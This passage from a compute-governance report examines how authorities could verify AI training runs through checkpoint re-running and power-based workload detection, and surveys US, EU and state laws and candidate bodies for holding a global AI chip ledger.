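An authority can test a transcript by re-running part of it. It picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, loads the first, trains on the data recorded for that segment and checks whether the result is close to the second. It can't require an exact match because the hardware introduces random differences, but in some experiments these were small compared with the signs of cheating.

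The sampling rule for inspecting servers also applies to checking training runs. Suppose a developer divides the 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of declared work into 10,000 equal segments and invents 1,000 of them. Re-running 29 random segments gives a 95 percent chance of finding an invented one. That takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or just under four days on 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. With more frequent checkpoints, each segment would take less compute to re-run, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints.

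Agreeing on where to do this is harder. The developer won't want its weights and data to leave the building, and the authority won't trust chips that the developer controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore calls for a data centre that both sides trust, which it describes as "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest that the authority supply and guard the chips while the developer watches everything that leaves the site.

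Reproducing a segment shows that the recorded steps lead to the recorded weights, but not that the developer performed those steps during the declared run, because someone might construct a false transcript that also reproduces. Baker and colleagues report two further checks proposed by Choi and colleagues. The first verifies that the initial weights and the order of the data were random, and the second looks for signs that each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently. An authority could support the first check by issuing a random number when the developer registers the run, which is another reason to register in advance.

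A false transcript might also join parts of different runs together. Re-running random segments would rarely find a single false join among 10,000 segments. It would work better to check every segment with a test that needs little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Choi and colleagues supported some of their checks with experiments, but Baker and colleagues consider the experimental evidence limited. Nobody can rule out a new kind of false transcript.

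Reinforcement learning weakens the check on data order. The model generates its training data as it learns, so nobody can randomize the order beforehand. Synthetic data causes a similar problem because inspectors can't check it against an outside source. The developer could hand over the program that generated the data, but inspectors would then have to examine that program too.

Inspectors can check inference more simply, by re-running a random sample of customers' requests on the declared model. They would also have to look for duplicate job entries, which a developer could use to account for chip-hours spent on something else.

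### Telling training from other work

Re-running can confirm declared work, but it can't show that supposedly idle chips were idle. The authority needs measurements from the chips or the building to check that. Workload classification uses software to infer from such measurements whether a chip is training a model, running a finished one or doing something else.

Four studies from 2026 tested this in different ways. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. These readings do not directly expose anything about the model or its data. Their main weakness is that they pass through software on the server, so the results apply to a data centre owner only if the chips prevent the owner from falsifying the readings.

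A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and measured the changing current. They found weight updates especially easy to recognise, because the chip mostly moves data during an update and draws less power.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but gave the software only recordings of permitted work (inference and idling), and the software then flagged anything that looked different. The authority therefore needs no examples of hidden training and doesn't have to guess how a developer might disguise it.

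*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a meter that measures the power of the whole building. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The paper's software follows that rhythm as it speeds up and slows down.

The results look strong, but none of the tests involved more than eight real chips working together:

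| Test | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip | Recognised 98.9 percent of training runs; wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other runs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one H200, with 17 language models | Sorted 97 percent correctly into training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, with one small model | Flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows of training; wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of text generation and 0.1 percent of idling |
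| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | Detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate |

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms in a large data centre. If the 3.06 percent rate held for 20,000 chips doing other work, about 600 would be wrongly flagged. Kimpson's monitor, which waits for several suspicious windows before raising an alarm, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if that rate held, the 43.2 million chip-hours in the worked example would produce about 4.9 million false alarms. An authority could ignore most isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms together, as they would during a large training run. But a customer's new software might also set off thousands of alarms at once.

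### Disguised training

Detection was less reliable when researchers tried to make training look like something else. Rahman and Tajdari tested detection software on twenty families of disguise, each time excluding the family being tested from the software's training examples. Accuracy averaged 92.2 percent but fell to about 43 percent for the hardest family. Gargiulo and Kulp caught at least 99 percent of three disguises and 48 to 88 percent of a fourth. Adding a rule for detecting weight updates raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent. The four disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a developer who avoided detection would still lose much of the benefit.

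Kimpson's monitor caught all five disguises he tried, but he did not test it against an operator who adjusted a disguise to defeat it. The recordings of permitted work are a more obvious weakness. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor raised an alarm for almost the whole time the chip was idle, so an inspector would soon notice the mistake. When he added training to them, the monitor could miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips do during the recordings. They could also run some training later to test the monitor, but in one of Kimpson's experiments the monitor still passed that test after it had stopped detecting disguised training.

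In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, only one of eight disguises defeated the building's power meter. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale training, this kind of disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same quality. If the same increase applied to the worked example, the remaining 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model only as good as one trained without the disguise on about 0.5 to 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Nobody has measured the increase in a frontier run or tested the method on a real data centre.

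The building's meter detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a rhythm similar to training can also raise an alarm. A harder problem is finding undeclared runs at the many data centres that will have declared some training, because a second run would look much like the first. These methods are therefore most useful for chips declared as idle or serving customers. Reinforcement learning could still escape notice on such chips, because it includes a stage in which the model produces answers, which is inference. Neither test with a current probe included reinforcement learning.

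### Network records and counters on the chip

Sensors on the network could show whether chips are exchanging the data that a declared run should produce. Baker and colleagues point out that recording all the traffic would be impractical, because a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. The sensors would have to record random samples or analyse the data as it passed.

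*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the data centre's connection to the outside world instead. A verifier would hash and time-stamp all the traffic, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matched those hashes. This needs equipment at one point in the building rather than on every chip, but someone would still have to check the declared work against the hashes.

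An authority could also make large training runs impractical on chips declared for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests putting these chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group but only a very slow link to anything outside it. The slow link could carry customers' questions and answers, but not the much larger volume of data that groups exchange when training one model together. The limit would need only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would have to make sure that nobody added another cable.

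The most direct way to measure chip use would be an operation counter on the chip that the owner can't alter. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters were designed for finding faults, and the owner can access them through firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, an authority would have to estimate FLOP from chip-hours.

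## Which parts of such a ledger does the law already provide for?

A ledger needs stock reports, transfer notices and run entries, which companies will file reliably only if a law requires them to. No country requires all three, but several laws and bills cover some of them. Current US federal measures cover chips that go abroad, and European and US state laws cover the companies that train large models.

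### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would come closest to creating a ledger of chips. Huizenga offered one version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual US defence bill. It would make the Secretary of Commerce require a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to detect illegal diversion, for every covered chip that a company exports. It would also allow, but not require, the Secretary to verify who owns an exported chip and to keep a record of the chips' locations and current end-users.

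The Secretary could demand data from almost anyone who handles the chip, including its designer, the factory that makes it and the company guarding it. TSMC would not have to add a security mechanism to a chip that another company designed, but it might have to hand over information about the chip. That information could be very important, because a factory is the most likely place to find a complete list of ECIDs. The amendment never mentions serial numbers or other identifiers, but it lets the Secretary demand whatever information the record needs, and a record of each product's location presumably needs some way to tell products apart.

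The amendment also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. As written, that includes a resale between two foreign companies. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for enforcement against that kind of transfer. Breaking the Act would count as breaking the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on such exports, and would carry the same penalties.

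The law is less clear about chips exported in the past. The power to verify a chip's location applies to any chip that someone "has" exported, but the power to demand data refers to chips "being" exported or transferred. The Secretary could probably verify the location of a chip exported in 2023, but might have trouble making its seller explain where it went.

### Four ways to comply

The amendment lists four kinds of mechanism:

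| Mechanism | What it would add to a ledger |
|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | A physical count |
| Periodic statements from an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for | The custodian's own word |
| Delay checks from trusted landmark servers | A maximum distance for each chip that answers |
| Anything else that gives "significant confidence" | Depends on the method |

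The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the record might contain a count for one data centre and only a signed statement for another. Of the two, only the count is certain to produce the closing stock figure that a material balance needs.

The final rule could also require companies to tell BIS if a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be after they have had a reasonable time to repair it. BIS would then receive a list of problem chips but not necessarily a list of all chips. If a data centre reported no problems, BIS would need other evidence to know whether its chips had passed the check or had not been checked.

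The amendment includes some limits that protect the industry. It does not direct the Secretary to require a remote off-switch or a change to a chip's hardware. The Secretary could waive the requirements altogether if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if existing export powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

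The timetable is slow compared with the growth of the industry:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days after enactment |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days after enactment |
| Final rule | One year after enactment |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment |
| Commerce may make stronger mechanisms compulsory | Up to two years after that review |

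If the president signed the Act in mid-December 2026, the first requirements could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030. At the growth rate Emberson reports, the world's AI computing capacity would more than triple in the first year. Rehman finds the deadlines far too long and notes that a version from May 2025 had shorter ones. The Act's deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster.

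### Chips inside the United States

The amendment does not direct the Secretary to apply any requirement to chips in the United States, and its record covers only chips that have gone abroad. That scope is reasonable for export control, but it provides no records for domestic oversight, and a treaty would lack figures for chips in the United States. The five largest U.S. owners hold an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, although some of their chips are abroad.

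The exclusion also makes the record less useful against smuggling. Suppose a company in Texas buys 40 chips and posts them to Hong Kong labelled as toys. It files no export paperwork, so the record has no entry for them. The seller's books show a lawful domestic sale, and the amendment wouldn't make the buyer prove it still has the chips. To catch this, a ledger would have to start at the first sale, wherever that takes place.

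### Where the bill stands

Congress had not enacted the Chip Security Act by early December 2026. The House passed its version of the defence bill 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, while the Senate had not agreed to begin debate. By late November the Senate's version contained several measures on China's access to AI chips (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

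On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the leaders needed to add the Act to the final package. Eastland reported this from unnamed sources before the leaders had released the text, and both chambers still had to vote. She says the final version requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad. That is consistent with the June list of mechanisms, but it doesn't show whether the final version kept the optional record.

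The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment instead requires them to the extent consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's own report to Congress, so the department would have a large say in how strict its own duty was.

### The rule on remote access

Another US measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November 2026 and deals partly with how people use chips after delivery. It responds to Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries instead of importing them.

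A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, which is consistent with an H100's TPP of about 16,000.

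At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s would need a little over four months to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, and just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule limits the capacity a customer can access at once and doesn't count chip-hours. A customer who rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one who rents 1,400 for a month exceeds it, even though the first gets six times as many chip-hours.

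An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between buildings if the buildings work together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that "linked data centers" are separate sites whose physical or digital connections let them operate as one pool. Rentals across unconnected sites are harder to detect. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies, and each company would see a customer below the limit. Finding all 7,000 chips would require combining the companies' customer records. The developer would lose efficiency by training across separate sites, but could run ten smaller jobs without difficulty.

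### Who checks the customers

Before shipping, the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier will be presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt first. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Singapore company that trains models for a Chinese company counts as giving that company access.

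These duties create useful records, but the records are scattered among private companies. Katten advises operators to keep a running total of the computing each customer group receives across linked sites. Each operator would then have a small ledger of chip use, which BIS would see only if it asked.

If a data centre starts providing that much computing to a restricted company after its chips arrive, its owner or operator also needs a licence. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell their customers so. Data centres that already served such companies when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

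One exemption produces a more direct record of use. Computing solely for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for an online shopper, needs no licence if the supplier files details with BIS. According to Katten, these include the customer, the total TPP and the checks the supplier made. The firm also warns that the rule's text seems to conflict with its introduction, under which operators of these systems need a licence after 90 days.

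It is uncertain whether BIS has the legal power to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests that it thought its existing powers might fall short. The bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House, and Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act in the defence package also addresses the subject. If Congress passes neither and a court narrows the rule, the government would lose much of its new information about who uses American chips abroad.

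### What the monthly reports contain

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. If the final recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, no licence is needed, but BIS must receive monthly reports.

The party that sends the chips must file the report. Katten says in its opening summary that the American recipients report, but its fuller explanation assigns that duty to the exporter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) likewise names the exporter, re-exporter or transferor.

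A report is due on the first business day of the month after the transaction. The National Law Review (2026) lists the report's contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any other end users, the export-control class, the product name and stock-keeping number, the TPP, the quantity and the date. All units of the same model share a stock-keeping number.

These reports would fill in much of a ledger entry, including the model, computing power, new holder and date. They would leave out the identifier, the field that makes reconciliation easy. BIS could learn that a company sent 1,000 H200s to a data centre in Malaysia in December, but an inspector who found 1,000 H200s there in March could not use the report to tell whether they were the same ones.

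The reports also come from only one side. Neither the National Law Review nor Katten describes any duty on the recipient to report it if only 960 of the 1,000 chips arrive, or on BIS to compare the reports with other records. A report from the recipient would not always help, because when an American cloud company ships its own chips to its own building abroad, the sender and the receiver belong to the same group.

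BIS could still go beyond what the rule requires and compare these figures with customs filings or Nvidia's sales records. If the Chip Security Act became law, BIS could also order inventories at the same sites. It would then have receipts from the monthly reports and a closing count from the inventories. It would lack an opening balance, because the reports began only in November 2026. It would also lack many of the transfers that need a licence, unless it added them from its licensing files.

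The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also gets information from chip factories, further up the supply chain. Its rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that factories make on the companies ordering from them. The law firm ArentFox Schiff describes quarterly reports on "authorized" chip designers, which reach BIS through the factories. Since April 2026, the "authorized" category has included companies only for the first 180 days after they apply for full approval. The reports help BIS know who is ordering advanced chips, but a census would need figures for all designers, including those with full approval.

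### The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers and required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere. Most countries in the middle tier would each have had an allowance of roughly 50,000 H100s over three years, with exceptions for small orders and for data centres that BIS had approved in advance.

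To enforce an allowance, an authority has to keep a running total of what each country has received, so the rule would have pushed BIS towards keeping a ledger of shipments, though it would not have required a count of what remained in each country. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule and says it never enforced it, so the allowances don't show how well such totals would have worked.

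### Malaysia's plan

An importing country may take the next step. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The outlet's one-sentence mention gives no start date and doesn't name the agency that would receive the figures, so the requirement is best treated as a stated intention.

If Malaysia puts the two disclosures into effect, they would complement the permit it already requires for re-exporting American AI chips. Subtracting permitted re-exports from imports would give a rough book inventory for each data centre, which officials could roughly check against electricity use. For example, if a company with no re-export permits disclosed importing 10,000 H200s, which need about 14 megawatts, but never drew more than seven megawatts, officials would have a reason to visit.

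Malaysia's import figures would also supply the importer's side of the trade, which the American monthly reports lack. The two governments could compare the two sets of figures shipment by shipment if they agreed to share the data and used the same unit. Without identifiers, they could match only quantities and dates. This is better than matching yearly totals, which cause the OPCW so much trouble, but worse than matching a list of chips.

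### Reporting duties for training runs

For about 15 months, the United States had a legal basis for collecting data on both AI chips and training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. They had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the weights, and share safety test results.

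Companies and other organisations separately had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. A cluster that size could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month at 40 percent utilisation. An official with both reports could have compared a cluster's likely output with the runs its owner declared, but the order didn't direct anyone to do so. It also left a large gap, since a developer could have trained a reportable model on 30,000 chips over several months without having to report the cluster.

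In September 2024 Commerce proposed turning these duties into quarterly reports, which would also have covered plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

The European Union's AI Act still has a threshold, which is ten times lower. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP in training. It must also keep technical documents stating the amount of computation used in training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption, which the Commission's AI Office can request. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

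The unit of record is the model, so failed runs and small experiments need no notification. The Act also doesn't require the data centre to report the chip-hours independently, so the Commission has no routine second source for the developer's total. The Commission can demand further information or evaluate a model, but these are powers to investigate a particular case.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate the total either from the number of chips, their running time and their utilisation, or from the size of the model and its training data, with an error of up to 30 percent. A developer who honestly estimates 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore have used 1.1 × 10²⁵ and never notified anyone. Requiring both estimates would be an easy improvement, because a large difference between them would need an explanation.

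American state laws require even less information about training runs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law doesn't require anyone to file an entry for each run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar safety duties and requires large developers to register with a state office. The resulting list of companies will be a useful start for a ledger of runs, but it won't record the runs themselves.

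An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further. It would have required yearly outside audits of developers. It would also have required operators of large clusters to identify customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether they intended to train one, and keep records for seven years. An auditor could then have compared a developer's account of a run with its cloud provider's.

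### The duties compared

In this table, "cross-checked" means that the law makes someone routinely compare one party's report with another's.

| Duty | Who reports | What is recorded | Who receives it | Cross-checked? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act record, June 2026 text | Anyone in the supply chain whom Commerce asks | Location and current end-user of exported chips | Commerce | No; audits are one option | Before Congress |
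| Monthly reports under the November rule | Exporter, re-exporter or transferor | Parties, destination, product, TPP, quantity and date | BIS | No duty described | In force |
| Customer checks under the November rule | Data centre | Customers' ownership and control | Supplier; BIS on request | Supplier must resolve warning signs | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Exporters and approved data centres | Shipments counted against national allowances | BIS | Never put into practice | Rescinded |
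| Malaysian disclosure | Data centres | GPU imports and power use | Not announced | Not announced | Planned |
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers and cluster owners | Training plans, weights and tests; cluster location and computing power | Commerce | No | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Developer | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP; computation, time and energy in technical documents | European Commission | No; it can investigate | In force |
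| California's 2025 law | Developers | Safety frameworks and serious incidents | The public and a state office | No | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Company registration, safety plans and incidents | State authorities | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |

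## Who should hold the ledger, and who should be able to read it?

Companies already send records of chips and training runs to several places. To reconcile these records, a single body has to bring them together. That body would know where the chips are, who rents them and what the largest AI companies are about to train, so it matters which body does this.

### Five possible holders

The holder needs legal power to demand reports and enough evidence to check them. It should gain nothing from a false balance, and it needs staff to follow up discrepancies. Under a treaty, rival governments also have to trust it. None of the five main candidates meets all of these conditions. The entries below are judgements, because nobody has yet run a full chip ledger:

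| Holder | Power to compel reports | Evidence it can see | Conflict of interest | Trust among rival states | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control agency | Strong over exporters | Licences, shipments, some site visits | Its department also promotes exports | Low | Few inspectors abroad |
| Domestic AI regulator | Strong at home | Developers' and cloud companies' records | Pressure to help its own country's AI industry | Low | Knows models better than warehouses |
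| Chip makers | Only through contracts | Their own production and sales | Their customers pay them | Low | Ample |
| Non-profit register | None of its own | Whatever companies send | Depends on who funds it | Possible | Starts from nothing |
| International agency | Only through member states | National reports and agreed inspections | Pressure from its most powerful members | Best of the five | Takes years to build |

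### National agencies

An export-control agency such as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could start soonest, because it already licenses exports and visits buyers. The Chip Security Act would widen its powers. But BIS is short of inspectors. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist counted only six export-control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Congress gave the bureau $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year, about the price of 6,400 chips at $30,000 each.

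Finland's nuclear safeguards give an idea of how much work regular inspection takes. The country has 16 material balance areas, and its Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority makes about 40 inspections a year, according to the Stimson Center, an average of 2.5 per area. If BIS inspected data centres as often, 400 of them would need 1,000 visits a year. CNAS says BIS made about that many checks in 2021 for all goods together.

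BIS also lacks the independence that the IAEA wants nuclear accounting authorities to have. Its parent, the Commerce Department, promotes American exports, and a July 2025 executive order directs the department to promote complete packages of American AI technology. A BIS inspector who finds 1,000 chips missing from a foreign data centre may embarrass Commerce colleagues who helped win the sale.

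A domestic AI regulator would be better suited to hold records of training runs. It would know what developers had declared and could demand records of chip-hours from cloud companies, but it would have little authority over a warehouse in another country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes an arrangement in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before giving access. This would save a regulator some work, but it couldn't cover a developer that owns its chips, since no separate company controls access to them.

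The two agencies could keep separate databases. If both used the same chip identifiers and site numbers, the regulator could ask BIS whether a data centre had the 20,000 chips it reported.

### The makers as record-keepers

Nvidia could probably start a partial ledger faster than any government. It has sales records and engineers, and it can make reporting a condition of future deliveries. But a seller has little incentive to investigate its customers, as the Megaspeed audit showed. AMD would also be reluctant to send Nvidia a list of its buyers, and neither company can see the chips that Google makes for itself. Chipmakers should supply their records, which are essential evidence, to a ledger that someone else keeps.

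### OHGOOD, a non-profit register

The non-profit proposed on LessWrong is called the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (OHGOOD). Chipmakers would send it the identifier of every new AI chip. Buyers would have to confirm each transfer, so that a seller couldn't keep a chip and claim to have transferred it. Ideally, both sides would report the transfer within about seven days. Companies opening an account would have to prove their identity and name the people who really control them, and cloud companies would report rentals as temporary transfers.

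OHGOOD could not force anyone to do this. Three of the four ways it might secure compliance (a treaty, sanctions and national regulators) depend on governments. The fourth is a deposit paid by the chip's maker, for example 5 percent of the chip's price, which the register would return to the chip's current owner in five yearly instalments. For a $30,000 chip, the deposit would be $1,500, returned at $300 a year.

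The payment is more useful for detecting missing chips than for deterring smugglers, who might willingly give up $300 a year. An unclaimed instalment shows which chip may be missing and which last owner to ask about it. A dishonest owner could keep claiming the money for a chip it had secretly sold, so OHGOOD would also make random checks and keep part of the deposit if the records were wrong.

A deposit would be easier to start than a treaty because only the chipmakers would have to agree to it. But it would turn a small non-profit into a large financial institution. A 5% deposit on a million chips priced at $30,000 each would bring in $1.5 billion, so the register would need outside auditors for its money as well as its records.

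### Three designs for an international agency

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* starts with the United States and its allies. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety standards and check whether countries enforced them. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would control access to hardware. Its register would begin with reports from six companies, then add a chain of custody with random audits and, later, security features on the chips. In the last phase, members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that didn't comply with the agency's standards.

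Refusing to sell chips is a strong sanction against countries that import them, because anyone who wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new chips. It would have less effect on China, which makes some of its own. Belfield thinks the agency would probably not include China, given its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the existing export controls and Western fears of Chinese spying. Without China, the register would depend on outside estimates for Chinese-made chips. The agency would also take time to gain strong inspection powers. The IAEA began work in 1957 but didn't agree its model inspection rules until the early 1970s.

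Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would receive each country's register of chips, approve transfers and coordinate inspections. Either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could immediately change the limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

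Washington and Beijing would each check the technical body's ledger against findings from their own inspections and intelligence services, so neither would have to rely on it. That is a sensible way to deal with their mistrust of each other. It is less attractive to other countries, because they would hand their registers to a body that two foreign governments control.

The vetoes could also protect a country that cheats. Inspectors could enter a suspected undeclared site only if every council member agreed, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one at home. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it, although no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A chip treaty with this rule would be stronger, but China and the United States, whose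 membership matters most, might then refuse to sign.

Taiwan is another difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose an agency with less power. It would set standards, maintain the registry and issue warnings, but might have no formal authority over governments. Certified outside auditors would visit large data centres. National authorities would respond to warnings by seizing chips, stopping exports or cutting off software updates.

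The paper also argues that voluntary measures won't be enough, so the plan depends on governments acting on the warnings. Those governments would have the most influence over countries that import both chips and chipmaking tools. The United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan would be much harder to pressure, because other countries depend on their companies.

### What a federated ledger would share

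In a federated design, each country keeps a full ledger and sends part of it to an international agency. Nuclear safeguards work broadly like this. For chips, the division might be:

| Information | National authority | International agency | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identifiers | All chips in the country | Codes for chips that cross a border, and identifiers for inspected samples | Chips they are sending or receiving |
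| Site addresses | All sites | Large sites, and others before a visit | Only if the treaty requires it |
| Customers | Those renting large amounts | None by name | None |
| Training runs | All above the national threshold | Those above the treaty's threshold | Summary figures |
| Stock | Each company's total | Each country's total by size of site | Rounded national totals |

Suppose a Japanese dealer sells 1,000 chips to a French cloud company. The Japanese authority sends the agency a code for each chip, and the French authority does the same for each chip that arrives. If 960 codes match, the agency asks both authorities about the other 40. It never needs to learn the price or the rack where the chips will go.

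Belfield suggests that allied governments could begin by sharing limited, aggregated information about data centres and cloud computing jobs. That would be easier to agree on than sharing full lists, but totals wouldn't show which chips were missing.

Somebody must also have a duty to compare the ledgers. The Stimson Center reported in 2020 that STUK, the European Commission and the IAEA each kept accounts of Finland's nuclear material but did not compare the balances in their databases, so an error could go unnoticed for a long time. STUK did match shipments with receipts, using a script that staff ran by hand, but only when both the sender and the receiver were in Finland. A federated chip ledger checked the same way would miss many of the transfers that a smuggler is most likely to exploit.

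The agency would also need the right to pick entries at random from the full national ledgers. Otherwise a government could prepare a tidy extract for foreign inspectors and keep a different ledger for itself.

### The risks of collecting it all

A chip ledger would contain facts that companies hide from their competitors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires two weeks' notice of every transfer, and a notice could reveal that a developer was about to add 50,000 chips. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. He would limit inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors might examine only a few randomly chosen racks.

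Aggregated reports also protect trade secrets, though imperfectly. Suppose a country reports 48,000 chips in March and 58,000 in June. If only one company opened a data centre there that spring, its competitors can infer that the centre has about 10,000 chips. Rounding the figures or delaying publication would hide more, but would also make the figures harder for outside researchers to check.

A list of addresses could help thieves, saboteurs and military planners. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a site's location or computing capacity may reveal other strategic information. OHGOOD would still publish its whole register by default, arguing that openness leaves fewer places to hide chips and that the IAEA already publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. Such openness is reasonable for a campus of 100,000 chips, which satellites can see anyway, but harder to justify for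 a university's server room.

Access tiers would give different readers different levels of detail. The public could see national totals and the largest sites, national officials could see every address, and foreign inspectors could receive an address shortly before a visit. Governments have shared even more sensitive locations under restrictions. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates for their strategic weapons in a classified agreement that accompanied the START I treaty of 1991.

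These tiers would not protect a country from a government that is entitled to read the list. Scher and colleagues want chips in a limited number of declared places partly because other countries could then disable them if a member broke the agreement, a threat they regard as a deterrent. A government deciding whether to join may see the register as a target list for its rivals, and confidentiality rules cannot remove that objection.

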